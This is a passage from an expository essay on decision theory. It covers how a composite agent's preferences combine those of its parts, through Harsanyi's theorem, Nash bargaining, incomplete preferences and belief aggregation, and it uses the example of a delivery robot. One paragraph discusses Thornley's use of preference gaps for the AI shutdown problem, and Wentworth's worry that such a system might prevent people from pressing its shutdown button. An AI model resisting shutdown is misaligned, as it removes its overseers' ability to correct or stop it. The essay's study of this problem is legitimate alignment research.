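The critics accept this arithmetic but doubt that such a deal would survive among self-interested parties. Each has a reason to lie about how costly it is to serve. Alice gains by seeming cheap if the weights are already fixed, but by seeming expensive if the parties are still negotiating and will compensate whoever is harder to serve. A party that learns it will get no more cake has a reason to leave. Outsiders can also interfere. For example, a friend of Alice might offer the merged agent discounted pies on the condition that Alice eats them, which would divert Bob's money to her.

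Such critics would rather have the parties agree on a procedure that gives nobody a reason to cheat. In the best-known example, one person cuts the cake and the other chooses a piece. If Alice and Bob divide the day's money in this way, each can secure half of it without trusting anything the other says, but they get 5.5 cakes on average instead of 6. The result may also be hard to describe as one agent, since a procedure for reaching decisions need not have preferences of its own.

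How much this matters for a single agent depends on what its components can do. Speed and Safety can't misreport anything if their utility functions are lines in a program that somebody else wrote. A person's wish for leisure is a harder case, because people exaggerate to themselves how tired they are and break resolutions. The incentives to lie and to leave give a reason to doubt that a whole assembled from such parts would satisfy the premises of Harsanyi's theorem, though they don't refute the theorem itself.

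### Garrabrant's case against independence

Garrabrant (2022), in *Geometric Rationality*, goes further and holds that a rational agent may violate independence. The title refers to a family of techniques that maximise the expected logarithm of some quantity instead of its expectation. With several parties, this means maximising the product of their expected utilities, whereas Harsanyi would maximise a sum.

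The main example is a married couple choosing where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob's preference is stronger, so if these were the only options they would choose Boston. But there is an 80 per cent chance that Bob will get a job offer in California. Bob would like California much better than either city, and Alice would like it about as much as Boston. They agree to move to California if the offer comes. They also agree to move to Atlanta if it doesn't, because Bob already does well in the possible futures where it comes.

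The following utilities are invented, but they produce this pattern.

| | Bob | Alice | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Boston | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 80% California, otherwise Atlanta | 8.2 | 1.4 | 11.48 |
| 80% California, otherwise Boston | 8.8 | 1 | 8.8 |

Independence forbids this reversal, because the chance of California is the same in both plans.

Garrabrant argues that the couple would not lose money. If they agree on Atlanta as the fallback, the offer doesn't come, and somebody offers to switch them to Boston for a penny, they would refuse, because they still take into account the futures in which they went to California. Epstein and Segal used the same remedy against repeated tossing, but Garrabrant extends it to agreements that nobody made. If the couple had never thought about a fallback and the offer was suddenly withdrawn, they could still ask what they would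 have agreed on beforehand and do that. Garrabrant thinks it makes sense for one person to treat their different kinds of preferences in this way.

With the utilities in the table, independence can't be restored just by treating "Atlanta after a failed application" as a different outcome from plain Atlanta, as readers of the example have suggested. The couple prefers Boston as the fallback if the chance of the offer is below one in eighteen, and Atlanta if it is higher. The application fails in either case, so the outcome would also have to specify how likely the offer had been. As with the coin toss, Alice's and Bob's own utilities don't depend on that probability.

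A better objection is that Bob could compensate Alice. They could agree to move to Boston if the offer fails and to spend some of Bob's money on whatever Alice would miss. Garrabrant concedes that a couple who can transfer utility at a fixed rate should maximise the sum at that rate, and chose a large decision so that compensation would be difficult. It is less obvious that compensation is difficult within one person, since a person's aims often share time, money and energy, and an aim that loses out in one decision can be given more of these in another.

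### The Pareto frontier

A separate argument for weighted sums doesn't require the whole to satisfy independence. Suppose the robot has three routes and can also choose between them at random. On scales from 0 to 10, the high street gives Speed 10 and Safety 0, the canal path gives Speed 0 and Safety 10, and the back streets give Speed 8 and Safety 6. Each route is a point on a graph of Speed's expected utility against Safety's. A random choice between two routes lies on the straight line between their points, so the attainable results fill a triangle.

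The Pareto frontier consists of the two upper right sides of this triangle, one from (10, 0) to (8, 6) and the other from (8, 6) to (0, 10). We can draw a straight line through any point on the frontier so that the whole triangle lies on one side. Some weighted sum has the same value everywhere on that line and a higher value beyond it. No attainable result lies beyond the line, so the point maximises that weighted sum.

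| Weights on Speed and Safety | High street | Back streets | Canal path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| 1 and 1 | 10 | 14 | 10 |
| 1 and 2 | 10 | 20 | 20 |

The back streets are at a corner of the frontier, so any ratio of Speed's weight to Safety's from 1:2 to 3:1 supports them. Along each straight stretch, only one ratio works. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, notes that the weights are also unique wherever the frontier is smoothly curved.

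Random choice matters here because it makes the set of results convex. Suppose the back streets gave only (4, 4) and the robot couldn't randomise. Neither the high street nor the canal path would be better for both components, yet with any weights, one of them would score higher than the back streets. Once the robot can toss a coin, it can get (5, 5), and (4, 4) is no longer on the frontier. The argument also assumes that the components agree on probabilities. If they don't, they can gain by betting against each other, as in a theorem by Andrew Critch.

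This argument concerns a single choice, whereas Harsanyi's theorem concerns a whole ranking of lotteries. The fair-chances robot ranks lotteries by the lower of the two expected utilities. On the original routes, its best plan is to randomise, taking the back streets with probability 5/6 and the canal path with probability 1/6, which gives each component 6⅔. This point is on the frontier and maximises the sum with weights 1 and 2. But each route alone has the same weighted sum, so the weights don't explain why the robot chose the mixture. The robot still violates independence, since it strictly prefers the mixture to either route. So an agent's choice of a point on the frontier doesn't show that it ranks all lotteries by a weighted sum.

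The argument does support a modest conclusion about agents about to merge. They would want a result on the frontier, since otherwise they could all do better, and they can get one by creating an agent that maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities. If the result they want is on a straight stretch of the frontier, as with the cake, they can first toss a coin to decide which of two such agents to create. The coin toss meets their preference for fair chances during the negotiation, so the agent they create can satisfy independence.

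### Bargaining and the weights it produces

The frontier argument doesn't determine which point to choose. The best-known proposal, which John Nash published in 1950, maximises the product of the parties' gains over what they would get without an agreement. If Speed and Safety would both get 0 without an agreement, the back streets have the largest product, 8 × 6 = 48, and no random mixture exceeds it.

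Some weighted sum always supports Nash's choice, and one can calculate the weights. Suppose the bargain gives gains of $g_1$ and $g_2$, and another attainable result differs from it by $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$. Because the attainable set is convex, the parties could move a small step from the bargain towards the other result. At the start, the logarithm of the product changes at the rate

$$\frac{\delta_1}{g_1}+\frac{\delta_2}{g_2}.$$

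The bargain already maximises the product of the parties' gains, so a small move towards another attainable result can't increase that product. Therefore, no attainable result has a larger weighted sum of gains than the bargain when each party's weight is 1 divided by its gain from the bargain. For the back streets, the weights are ⅛ and ⅙, and the weighted sum is 2, compared with 1.25 for the high street and about 1.67 for the canal path.

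Treutlein works through a case with a curved frontier. Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5, and each can spend them on either person's goals. Alice's utility is proportional to the total spent on her goals, while Bob's has diminishing returns. If both are selfish, Alice gets 10 and Bob about 3.16. In the Nash bargain, each spends about 1.85 units on Bob's goals and the rest on Alice's, which gives them about 11.3 and 3.84. This outcome maximizes the weighted sum of their utilities when Alice's weight is 1 and Bob's is about 1.92. Both people have to use the same weights, because if they traded off the two goals at different rates, each could shift some spending so that both did better.

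Nash's rule gives the same answer whatever scales the utilities have. If Safety's numbers were ten times as large, every product would be too, and Safety's weight would fall to a tenth. The rule therefore doesn't need a common scale, which components known only through their preferences lack. It also ensures that nobody loses by agreeing. Treutlein shows that adding utilities after rescaling them to equal variance can't ensure this. In the example, both utilities already have the same variance, so the variance rule ranks (−1, 3) above the (0, 0) that the parties would get on their own, and the first party would refuse.

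However, applying the rule requires knowing what happens if there is no agreement. Treutlein leaves open how to determine this for agents that never actually negotiate. For two parts of one robot, there may be no fact of the matter.

When the parties can pay each other, bargaining and adding differ much less. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* observes that if each party has enough of some shared currency to pay for any change, the frontier becomes a straight line. Nash's rule then chooses whatever maximises the total surplus, as adding would, and achieves fairness through payments that split the surplus equally.

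Bargaining and fixed weights differ most clearly when the options change. In a version of the example with the world-saving and game-playing parts, there are five equally likely situations. An hour of work does 1 unit of good in situation 1, 2 units in situation 2, and so on up to 5, while an hour of play is always worth 1. Because the world-saving part makes up two thirds of the person, the bargain maximises the square of that part's utility times the other part's utility. The best plan is to work all the time in situations 3, 4 and 5 and play in 1 and 2. Over the five situations, the world-saving part gets a total of 12 and the game-playing part gets 2. *Solving for the optimal work-life balance with geometric rationality* describes the plan as a trade, in which each part gives up time where the other has more to gain.

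If the parts instead struck a separate bargain in each situation, the person would always work two thirds of the time, and the totals would be 10 and 1⅔. Both parts do better with a single agreement that covers every situation. The person then behaves exactly like someone who maximises a weighted sum, with weight 1 on good done and 3 on play. Working scores higher in situations 4 and 5, playing scores higher in 1 and 2, and they tie in 3. Both parts have to keep the agreement, however, since in situation 5 the part that wants to play gets nothing.

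The weights of 1 and 3 hold only for this set of situations. If the parts had also allowed for a sixth, equally likely situation in which an hour of work did 100 units of good, they would have agreed on weights of 1 and 10. The person would then work only in the sixth situation and play in the original five.

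## Incomplete preferences and absolute priorities

Suppose the robot doesn't trade Speed off against Safety, and changes its plans only when neither component ranks the new plan lower. It then finds one lottery at least as good as another exactly when both components do. Pareto preference holds by definition. Independence holds because mixing two lotteries with a third in the same proportion shrinks every difference in expected utility by the same factor and can't reverse any of them. Completeness fails because Speed prefers B (early, collision) to C (late, no collision) and Safety prefers C to B, so the robot leaves the two unranked.

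Leaving two options unranked is different from being indifferent between them. Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, distinguishes the two by considering what happens when one option improves. An indifferent agent will prefer the improved option, however small the improvement. But if C gains a 1 per cent chance that the parcel arrives early, Speed still prefers B and Safety still prefers the improved C, so the robot still leaves B and the improved C unranked. No single utility function can describe these preferences. If unranked options had equal utility, C and the improved C would both have the same utility as B, and so as each other. But the robot prefers the improved C to C, because Speed prefers it and Safety is indifferent.

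### Decisions by unanimity

Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, illustrates such preferences with pizza. Someone prefers either pepperoni or mushrooms to plain cheese, and prefers both toppings together to either alone. If they have one of the single-topping pizzas and are offered the other, they keep the one they have. One could still number the options so that every actual preference goes from a lower number to a higher one, with pepperoni at 1 and mushrooms at 2, or the other way round. Wentworth objects that either numbering treats the person as having an unknown preference between the two, when in fact they would keep whichever they had.

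A committee of two describes these preferences better. One member wants pepperoni whether or not there are mushrooms, the other wants mushrooms whether or not there is pepperoni, and the committee accepts a swap only if neither member loses by it. Nobody can trade the committee back to the pizza it started with and leave it poorer for paying for the swaps, because every swap it accepts leaves both members at least as well off. Wentworth points out that for any preferences without cycles over finitely many options, some committee that requires unanimity will reproduce them.

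Wentworth mainly applies the idea to systems whose preferences depend on their history. In a market, for example, the traders' wealth depends on which trades have already happened, and they will never give some of it to one another for nothing. Two markets with the same prices may therefore accept different trades. Human behaviour also seems to depend heavily on history, and Wentworth conjectures that a committee of utility maximisers describes it better than a single utility function does.

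This is weak evidence about what is inside a person. The committee's members are constructed from the person's preferences. Such a description can always be found, so finding one doesn't show that the parts exist, as with the many lists of components that fit one robot. The result does show that an agent without a utility function need not be exploitable in the way an agent with cyclic preferences is.

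### A range of weights

*Why Subagents?* doesn't cover lotteries, but economists had already proved a counterpart that does. If an agent's preferences satisfy all the expected-utility axioms except completeness, along with a slightly stronger form of continuity, the agent has a set of utility functions instead of one. It finds one lottery at least as good as another exactly when every function in the set gives the first at least as high an expected utility as the second. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015) use this description to extend Harsanyi's theorem in *Harsanyi’s Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*.

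Take first the case in which each component has complete preferences, with utility function $u_i$, while the whole may have gaps and so has a set $\mathcal U_0$ of utility functions. Pareto preference then holds exactly when every function in $\mathcal U_0$ has the form

$$c+w_1u_1+\dots+w_ku_k,\qquad w_1,\dots,w_k\ge 0.$$

Pareto indifference gives the same formula with weights of any sign. Unlike in Harsanyi's theorem, the weights may vary from one function in the set to another. The whole agent therefore has a range of weights, and it definitely prefers one option to another only if all the weights in that range give the same ranking.

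Suppose, for example, that the robot's weight on Safety is 1 and its weight on Speed is anything from ½ to 2. It can raise its chance of arriving early by 10 percentage points if it accepts a higher risk of collision. If the risk rises by 5 points or less, accepting is at least as good as refusing at every weight in the range, and the robot prefers to accept. If the risk rises by 20 points or more, the robot prefers to refuse. If the rise is between 5 and 20 points, the robot has no preference. Harsanyi's theorem is the special case in which the range contains a single ratio of weights, and the unanimity committee is the case in which it contains every ratio. The Pareto condition does not determine how wide the range should be.

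Components can have incomplete preferences as well. A safety component might not rank several scratches against one dent. A set $\mathcal U_2$ of utility functions then describes its preferences. Danan and colleagues show that, under Pareto preference and a technical condition, every utility function of the whole is still a weighted sum, with nonnegative weights, of one function from each component's set. But the weights may depend on which functions are chosen. The robot might weight Speed and Safety at ¾ and ¼ when Safety's function ranks the scratches as worse, and at ¼ and ¾ when it ranks the dent as worse. Separate lists of acceptable weights and acceptable utility functions wouldn't describe this robot, because only some pairings are allowed.

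If Pareto indifference is the only condition imposed, the weighted sum can include two utility functions from the same component with incomplete preferences, one with a positive weight and the other with a negative weight. Pareto indifference is a weak condition here because such a component is indifferent between two lotteries only if all its utility functions give them the same expected utility, which seldom happens.

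Under these results, the whole agent may ignore some of its components' indecision. Suppose Speed prefers the high street to the canal path, while Safety can't rank them. Pareto preference doesn't apply here, so the robot may complete Safety's ranking in favour of the canal path, give Speed little weight, and prefer the canal path, even though neither component finds it at least as good as the high street.

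Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, propose a condition that forbids this. Under their condition, Pareto\*, the whole must not find one lottery at least as good as another if no component does. Their theorem applies when there are two outcomes that every utility function of every component ranks in the same strict order. Pareto\* then requires that, for every choice of one utility function from each component's set, the whole has a utility function that is a weighted sum of the chosen ones, with no negative weights and at least one positive weight.

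Pareto preference requires each of the whole's utility functions to come from some combination of the components' functions, and Pareto\* requires each combination to yield one of the whole's functions. Together they imply that if all components share the same set of utility functions, the whole must have that set too, up to scale and zero point. Under Pareto preference alone, the whole could have just one of these functions.

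Pareto\* also implies that if every component leaves two lotteries unranked, the whole must leave them unranked too. This seems reasonable for a society, since a planner who ranked them would be imposing a view that no citizen holds. It is less compelling for a single agent, because the robot has to take some route, and a designer might well give it a fixed policy for cases that its components leave open. When the components have complete preferences, Pareto\* adds only one requirement to Pareto preference, which is that the whole cannot be indifferent to everything.

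### Filling the gaps by contract

Wentworth changed position in *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023), which argues that a unanimity committee with gaps in its preferences can pass up gains that all its members want, and that the members therefore have a reason to fill the gaps.

In their example, John and David share a pizza and rate the toppings as in the table. Three times, someone offers to replace their pizza with a randomly chosen one, and they accept only if both prefer the new one. John would veto swapping mushroom for anchovy, and David would veto swapping anchovy for pepperoni, yet both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. If each gave up that veto, they could sometimes get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy.

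Suppose they start with cheese and each offer is equally likely to be any of the five toppings. The last two columns give their chances of ending up with each topping.

| Topping | David's utility | John's utility | With vetoes | With contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 | 10.4% | 5.6% |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 | 23.2% | 28.0% |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 | 16.8% | 16.8% |
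| Sausage | 4 | 4 | 48.8% | 48.8% |

Under the contract, John promises never to veto a swap from mushroom to anchovy. A single random draw before the first offer decides whether David makes the matching promise about swaps from anchovy to pepperoni, which he does with probability 7/9. If David always promised, the chance of anchovy would fall to 15.2 per cent, and if he never did, it would rise to 22.4 per cent. At 7/9, the contract leaves it unchanged. The contract therefore only moves 4.8 percentage points of probability from mushroom to pepperoni, which raises each person's expected utility by 0.048.

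After the draw, the committee behaves as though it had a utility function. If David has promised, it ranks the toppings, from worst to best, as cheese, mushroom, anchovy, pepperoni and sausage, the same order as the plain sum of the two utilities (0, 3, 4, 5 and 8). If he hasn't promised, anchovy and pepperoni are tied and the other toppings keep their places, which matches the sum with David's utility counted double. So the contract amounts to a lottery between two sets of weights, like the coin toss that merging agents might use to decide which weighted sum their successor will maximise.

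The general argument has three steps.

1. Suppose the committee prefers Y to X but ranks neither of them against Z. Let its members agree, with some probability, to accept swaps from X to Z and, with some other probability, swaps from Z to Y. Agreeing to the former makes Z more frequent and agreeing to the latter makes it less frequent, so they can choose the two probabilities to leave the frequency of Z unchanged. On balance, the contract turns some X into Y.
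2. If there are no such triples, then options that the committee leaves unranked fall into groups, and it ranks any two groups consistently. Numbering the groups from worst to best gives a utility function.
3. A committee with gaps of the kind in step 1 thus has a reason to change, and it stops changing only once it has a utility function. The exception is a breakdown in bargaining over which contract to sign.

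The first step doesn't always work. Suppose John and David start with mushroom instead of cheese. Under the vetoes they can never end up with anchovy, so any contract that lets them accept it makes it more likely. If both promise for certain, 15.2 percentage points of probability move from mushroom to anchovy. Pepperoni becomes no more likely, because they are offered it equally often whether they hold mushroom or anchovy. John would refuse to sign. The gap between mushroom and anchovy then persists even though every topping is on offer, so whether a committee gains by filling a gap depends on its starting point as well as its preferences.

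The utility function the contract produces also ranks only toppings. Harsanyi's theorem requires the committee to rank lotteries over toppings too, in a way that satisfies independence, and a contract about swaps doesn't ensure this.

Contracts may also fail because the members know things about themselves that the others don't. If David promises for certain, John gains 0.08 and David gains 0.032, while under the randomised contract each gains 0.048. Each has a reason to exaggerate how much giving up a veto would hurt, and if both exaggerate enough they may sign nothing. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that this difficulty is general. When a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, and it is uncertain whether a trade would benefit them both, no voluntary procedure without outside money guarantees that they trade whenever both could gain. As with dividing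 the cake, this matters only for components that can misreport what they want.

### Planning ahead

Elliott Thornley replied that Wentworth and Lorell consider only one way of deciding with incomplete preferences, the short-sighted veto. A committee could instead look ahead and rule out any sequence of swaps if another available sequence leads to a result that is at least as good for every member and better for at least one. It could then choose freely among the remaining sequences. If John and David have mushroom and know that they can swap it for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, they will at least make the first swap, which gives them the benefit of the contract without having to sign one.

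Thornley also raises a dilemma for the contract argument. A committee that foresees later offers can avoid bad sequences while keeping its gaps, and one that doesn't foresee them has no reason to change, because it won't know that it has missed anything. The argument works best when something far-sighted shapes a short-sighted agent, and Wentworth and Lorell themselves suggest a designer, evolution or the training of a neural network. But a designer who has a use for the gaps can leave them in.

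Wentworth answered that real agents seldom know which offers will come, as in the pizza example. Thornley responded that they can treat an uncertain future as a lottery and compare it with their other options as usual. If they have no preference between keeping the mushroom pizza and the lottery they would get by swapping it, neither choice is a mistake by their own standards.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) gives this reply a formal basis. Under its proposed rule, an agent considers the plans it now finds acceptable and picks any that wasn't strictly worse than another of them at an earlier point. Petersen proves that an agent with incomplete preferences that follows this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain that it could foresee. The result covers choice under uncertainty. With a suitable method of reasoning backwards from the end, it holds even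 if the probability of an event depends on what the agent plans to do afterwards. So avoiding dominated choices doesn't always require a utility function, though it may for committees that can't plan.

It is harder to say whether the gaps in such an agent's preferences matter. The plans available to John and David, including random mixtures of plans, give a convex set of pairs of expected utilities. Every plan that no other plan dominates therefore maximises some weighted sum of the two utilities, by the argument about the Pareto frontier. Anyone who watched the committee carry out one such plan could describe the committee as maximising a sum with fixed weights, although another committee with the same preferences might have picked a plan that fits different weights.

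Petersen answers that choosing an option is not the same as preferring it. Suppose a hungry and thirsty mule can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, which are equally far away in different directions. Once it starts walking, we can predict where it will end up, but its preferences haven't changed, and it could just as well have gone the other way. Wentworth objected that the agent's preferences still become complete, only at the moment when it picks a plan. The objection matters because Thornley wants to use preference gaps to build an AI system that has no preference about whether people press its shutdown button. Wentworth worries that if the system happens to pick a plan in which the button stays unpressed, it might then stop anyone from pressing it.

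Petersen's distinction is the right one for Harsanyi's theorem, because the theorem is about an agent's preferences over all lotteries, including those its plan leads it to pass up. One completed course of action is therefore poor evidence that the agent has fixed weights. To tell whether its preferences are complete, an observer would have to offer it the same choice repeatedly from the same starting point and check whether small improvements to one option change what it chooses.

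Petersen also considers agents that discover new options as they go along. If no new options appear, the agent's choices between incomparable options stay arbitrary. If new ones do appear, its past choices can force some later ones. But if the options divide into classes so that the agent can compare two options exactly when they are in the same class, its choice always remains arbitrary between at least as many options as there are classes.

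This sorting is possible only if comparability is transitive, which it isn't for the unanimity committee. The robot can compare D (early, no collision) with both B and C, since D is at least as good as either for both components, but it can't compare B with C. John and David can likewise compare sausage with both anchovy and pepperoni. The limit therefore doesn't apply to the committees that started the dispute.

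### Putting one component first

A whole can rank every pair of lotteries and still have no real-valued weights. Suppose a robot always takes the lottery with the lower chance of a collision, and considers the chance of arriving early only when the collision risks are exactly equal. Its preferences are complete and transitive, and they satisfy independence. They even satisfy the strong Pareto axiom, since the robot always prefers a lottery that is better for Speed and no worse for Safety. But the robot violates continuity, as does any agent that accepts no added risk of a collision for extra speed. It ranks C between D and B, yet no mixture of D and B is exactly as good as C.

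No weighted sum fits this robot. Because it prefers D to C, the weight $w_1$ on Speed would have to be positive. Let $w_2$ be the weight on Safety. An agent with these weights would accept a collision risk of $r$ in return for turning a certainly late parcel into a certainly early one whenever

$$w_1>r\,w_2,$$

and some risk is always small enough to meet this condition. With weights of 1 and 1,000,000, for instance, the agent would accept any risk below one in a million. The safety-first robot accepts none.

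The two agents rank the four sure outcomes in the same order and would disagree about lotteries only where the collision risks differ by less than one in a million, so an engineer could hardly tell them apart by observing their choices. Under the absolute priority, Speed would almost never have influence in practice, because two routes almost never carry exactly the same risk. If the robot could stay in the depot, where it can't hit anything, it would never deliver a parcel. This is a reason for designers to avoid absolute priorities between components, but it doesn't make such priorities incoherent. Someone who doubts continuity can reject Harsanyi's conclusion without giving up Pareto indifference or independence.

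What they can't escape is addition in a broader sense. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2019), in *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness*, prove a version of the theorem that assumes only transitivity and independence for the components and the whole. (They also require every lottery to be at least as good as itself.) In place of a single number, a lottery's value may be a list of numbers, or more generally a point in a vector space whose ordering may leave some points unranked. Pareto indifference then holds exactly when one can obtain the whole's values from the components' values by a linear map. With finitely many components, this means that

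$$U=L_1u_1+\dots+L_ku_k,$$

where each $L_i$ is a linear map that plays the part of a weight.

For the safety-first robot, the value of a lottery is the pair $(u_2,u_1)$, and the robot compares pairs as a dictionary orders words, by the first entry and then, if those are equal, by the second. This pair is a sum:

$$(u_2,u_1)=u_1\,(0,1)+u_2\,(1,0).$$

The weight on Speed is the pair $(0,1)$, which is positive but smaller than any positive multiple of $(1,0)$, the weight on Safety. The robot no longer has a finite rate at which it trades one component's utility for the other's, so the constant rate of exchange that Harsanyi's theorem implies depends on continuity. The ban on valuing combinations of successes holds even without continuity. The safety-first robot must still be indifferent between the A–D coin and the B–C coin, because both give the pair (½, ½).

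McCarthy and colleagues also describe preferences that violate both completeness and continuity. In their example, someone cares about fame, love and money. They can't say whether one unit of fame is better than one unit of love, but they prefer two units of either to one of the other. No amount of money makes up for even a small loss of fame or love, so money matters only when two options are equal in both. These preferences satisfy independence, so they can be aggregated in the same way. If fame, love and money each had their own component, money's weight would be infinitely smaller than the other two, and the ratio of fame's weight to love's would span the range from 1:2 to 2:1.

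## Components that hold different beliefs

Harsanyi's theorem requires the components and the whole to use the same probabilities. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) traces this requirement to the von Neumann–Morgenstern framework that Harsanyi used, in which people face the same lotteries and so can differ in their desires but not in the probabilities they assign.

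A robot choosing a route through a real town has no such agreed probabilities. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage extended expected utility theory to this situation. In his theory, an agent ranks *acts*, each of which leads to some outcome in every possible state of the world. If its ranking satisfies Savage's axioms, the agent behaves as though it had a utility for each outcome and a probability for each state. Each component that satisfies these axioms has its own probabilities, and the axioms don't require them to match those of the other components.

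### Agreement for incompatible reasons

Suppose the canal path passes through a narrow gate. If the gate is open, the robot arrives early but hits the gatepost (B). If it is shut, the robot has to turn back and arrives late without a collision (C). The high street is certainly open, and taking it gets the parcel there slightly late with a light scrape, an outcome each component values at 0.6.

| | Speed | Safety |
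|---|---|---|
| Canal path, gate open | 1 | 0 |
| Canal path, gate shut | 0 | 1 |
| Probability that the gate is open | 80% | 20% |
| Expected utility of the canal path | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Expected utility of the high street | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Both components prefer the canal path, Speed because it expects to get through and Safety because it expects to be turned back. If they shared a probability $p$ that the gate is open, the canal path would have utility $p$ for Speed and $1-p$ for Safety. These add up to 1, so they can't both exceed the 0.6 that each component gets from the high street. A robot that weights the components equally and uses any single probability that the gate is open will therefore take the high street, where the utilities add up to 1.2, even though both components prefer the canal path.

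Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls this kind of agreement spurious unanimity. In Mongin's example, everyone in a small, traditional country wants a bridge to its fast-growing neighbour. One group expects the bridge to end the old way of life and welcomes that change. The others treasure the old way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little extra convenience. Mongin argues that someone deciding on their behalf needs a reason to build the bridge, and that a preference alone isn't one. The reasons lie in people's beliefs and values, which conflict here, so the agreement supports neither building the bridge nor leaving it unbuilt.

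Gilboa and colleagues describe a starker case, in which two gentlemen both want to fight a duel, although each values winning at 1, calling it off at 0 and losing at −5. Fighting makes sense for both only if each puts his own chance of winning above five sixths.

The robot's components stop agreeing once they learn whether the gate is open. If it is open, Safety prefers the high street, and if it is shut, Speed does. The earlier argument for Pareto indifference was that only the components can influence the whole agent's preferences. Here both components favour the canal path, but at least one does so because of a bad forecast.

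### Combining beliefs and utilities at once

In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) study procedures that derive a group's beliefs only from its members' beliefs and its values only from their values. An obvious compromise between components, averaging their probabilities and separately adding up their utilities, is a procedure of this kind. Hylland and Zeckhauser prove that any such procedure that respects unanimous beliefs and always produces Pareto-optimal decisions must let one member dictate the group's beliefs.

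Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, takes one fixed list of preferences, as Harsanyi did, and asks whether a whole that satisfies Savage's axioms can also satisfy a Pareto condition. The gate shows why this is hard. Consider a plan that leads to outcome $x$ if the gate is open and $y$ if it is shut, and suppose the robot can also rank plans that lead to lotteries in either state. By the reasoning behind Harsanyi's theorem, Pareto indifference makes the robot's value for the plan a weighted sum of the components' expected utilities, each calculated from that component's own probabilities. Leaving out a constant, this is

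$$w_1[0.8\,u_1(x)+0.2\,u_1(y)]+w_2[0.2\,u_2(x)+0.8\,u_2(y)].$$

Grouping the terms by state gives

$$[0.8\,w_1u_1(x)+0.2\,w_2u_2(x)]+[0.2\,w_1u_1(y)+0.8\,w_2u_2(y)].$$

If the robot has a single utility function $U$ and assigns probability $q$ to the gate being open, the first bracket must equal $q\,U(x)$ and the second $(1-q)\,U(y)$, apart from constants. But when the components have equal weights, speed counts four times as much as safety in the first bracket and a quarter as much in the second, so no single $U$ can fit both. A single $U$ is possible only if one component's weight is zero, in which case the robot copies the other component's beliefs and utilities.

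Mongin's general result has the same pattern. Under the weaker Pareto conditions, and given technical restrictions that rule out overlap among the components, some component is a dictator. Under strong Pareto, which requires every weight to be positive, no solution exists. Savage's framework assumes that one can always divide an event into less probable ones, but *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* extends the analysis to finite sets of states, such as the gate's two states.

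The grouped formula also shows when the problem goes away. If the components share their probabilities, both brackets have the same ratio of weights and Harsanyi's result holds again. If they share a utility function instead, the whole agent can keep that function and average their probabilities. The problem can also go away when the components differ in both, provided that what a component expects has no connection with what it wants. Suppose the robot has four components, two that care only about speed and two that care only about safety, and in each pair one puts the chance of an open gate at 80 per cent and the other at 20 per cent. If all four have equal weight, the robot ranks plans exactly as it would if it added the speed and safety utilities and thought the gate equally likely to be open or shut.

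### Restricting the Pareto condition

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler keep the compromise and weaken the Pareto condition. They require the whole to share its members' indifference between two options only if all members agree on the probability of each option's possible results. In Savage's framework, with a technical condition on the probabilities, this weaker condition holds exactly when the whole's utility function is a linear combination of the members' utility functions and its probabilities are a linear combination of theirs.

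The half about utilities is Harsanyi's theorem applied to the agreed lotteries. The half about beliefs is more surprising, since the condition includes no rule for combining beliefs. The proof starts from an event that every member thinks exactly as likely as not. One bet pays a prize if the event happens, and another pays the same prize if it doesn't. Every member is indifferent between the two bets, so the whole must be too, which means it must also give the event a probability of one half. The proof then extends the argument to all events.

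The weights on beliefs need not match the weights on utilities. A robot could rely mainly on Safety's forecasts while caring mainly about Speed's aims. Without further conditions, either set may include negative weights, although the weights on beliefs must add up to one. If the robot gives Safety and Speed equal weight for both forecasts and utilities, it gives the open gate a probability of one half and takes the high street. Gilboa and colleagues cite the decision analyst Howard Raiffa, who in 1968 thought it right to follow the experts' average utilities and probabilities even when all the experts preferred something else.

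Later work lets each component have a range of probabilities instead of a single one. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) describes a result in which the whole agent has to respect the components' agreement only where their tastes don't differ over the relevant outcomes. The agent's utilities are then still a weighted sum of the components' utilities, and each probability in the agent's range is a weighted average of probabilities that the components accept.

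Even agreement about probabilities can mislead, as an urn example in Mongin shows. Suppose one ball in ten is white. Two people each draw a ball in private, put it back, and then say how likely it is that they drew an even number of white balls between them. Someone who has drawn a white ball will say 10 per cent, because the total is even only if the other person drew one too. If both say 10 per cent, any weighted average of their answers is also 10 per cent. But an observer who knows the set-up can infer that both balls were white, so the total is certainly even. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) makes the related objection that the restricted Pareto condition binds society to agreement that exists only because people have different private information. In the urn example, the two people could correct the mistake by telling each other their answers.

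Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose a more permissive test, under which agreement counts if some single belief would lead everyone to the same preference. An inventor who is 90 per cent sure that a start-up will succeed might sell half the profits to an investor who puts the chance at 30 per cent. Both would want the deal even if they shared either figure, because it moves risk to someone more willing to bear it. The canal path fails this test, since no probability makes both components prefer it. The shared belief may lie outside the range of the parties' actual beliefs, on the grounds that if each of them can be wrong, they can all be wrong. The test applies to only one proposed change at a time and doesn't give the whole agent a complete ranking.

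### Weights that follow predictions

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) keeps the full Pareto condition and drops the fixed weights. In its setting, two parties with different utility functions and different beliefs about the world are about to build a machine that will act for both. They want a policy that can't be improved for one party without making the other worse off.

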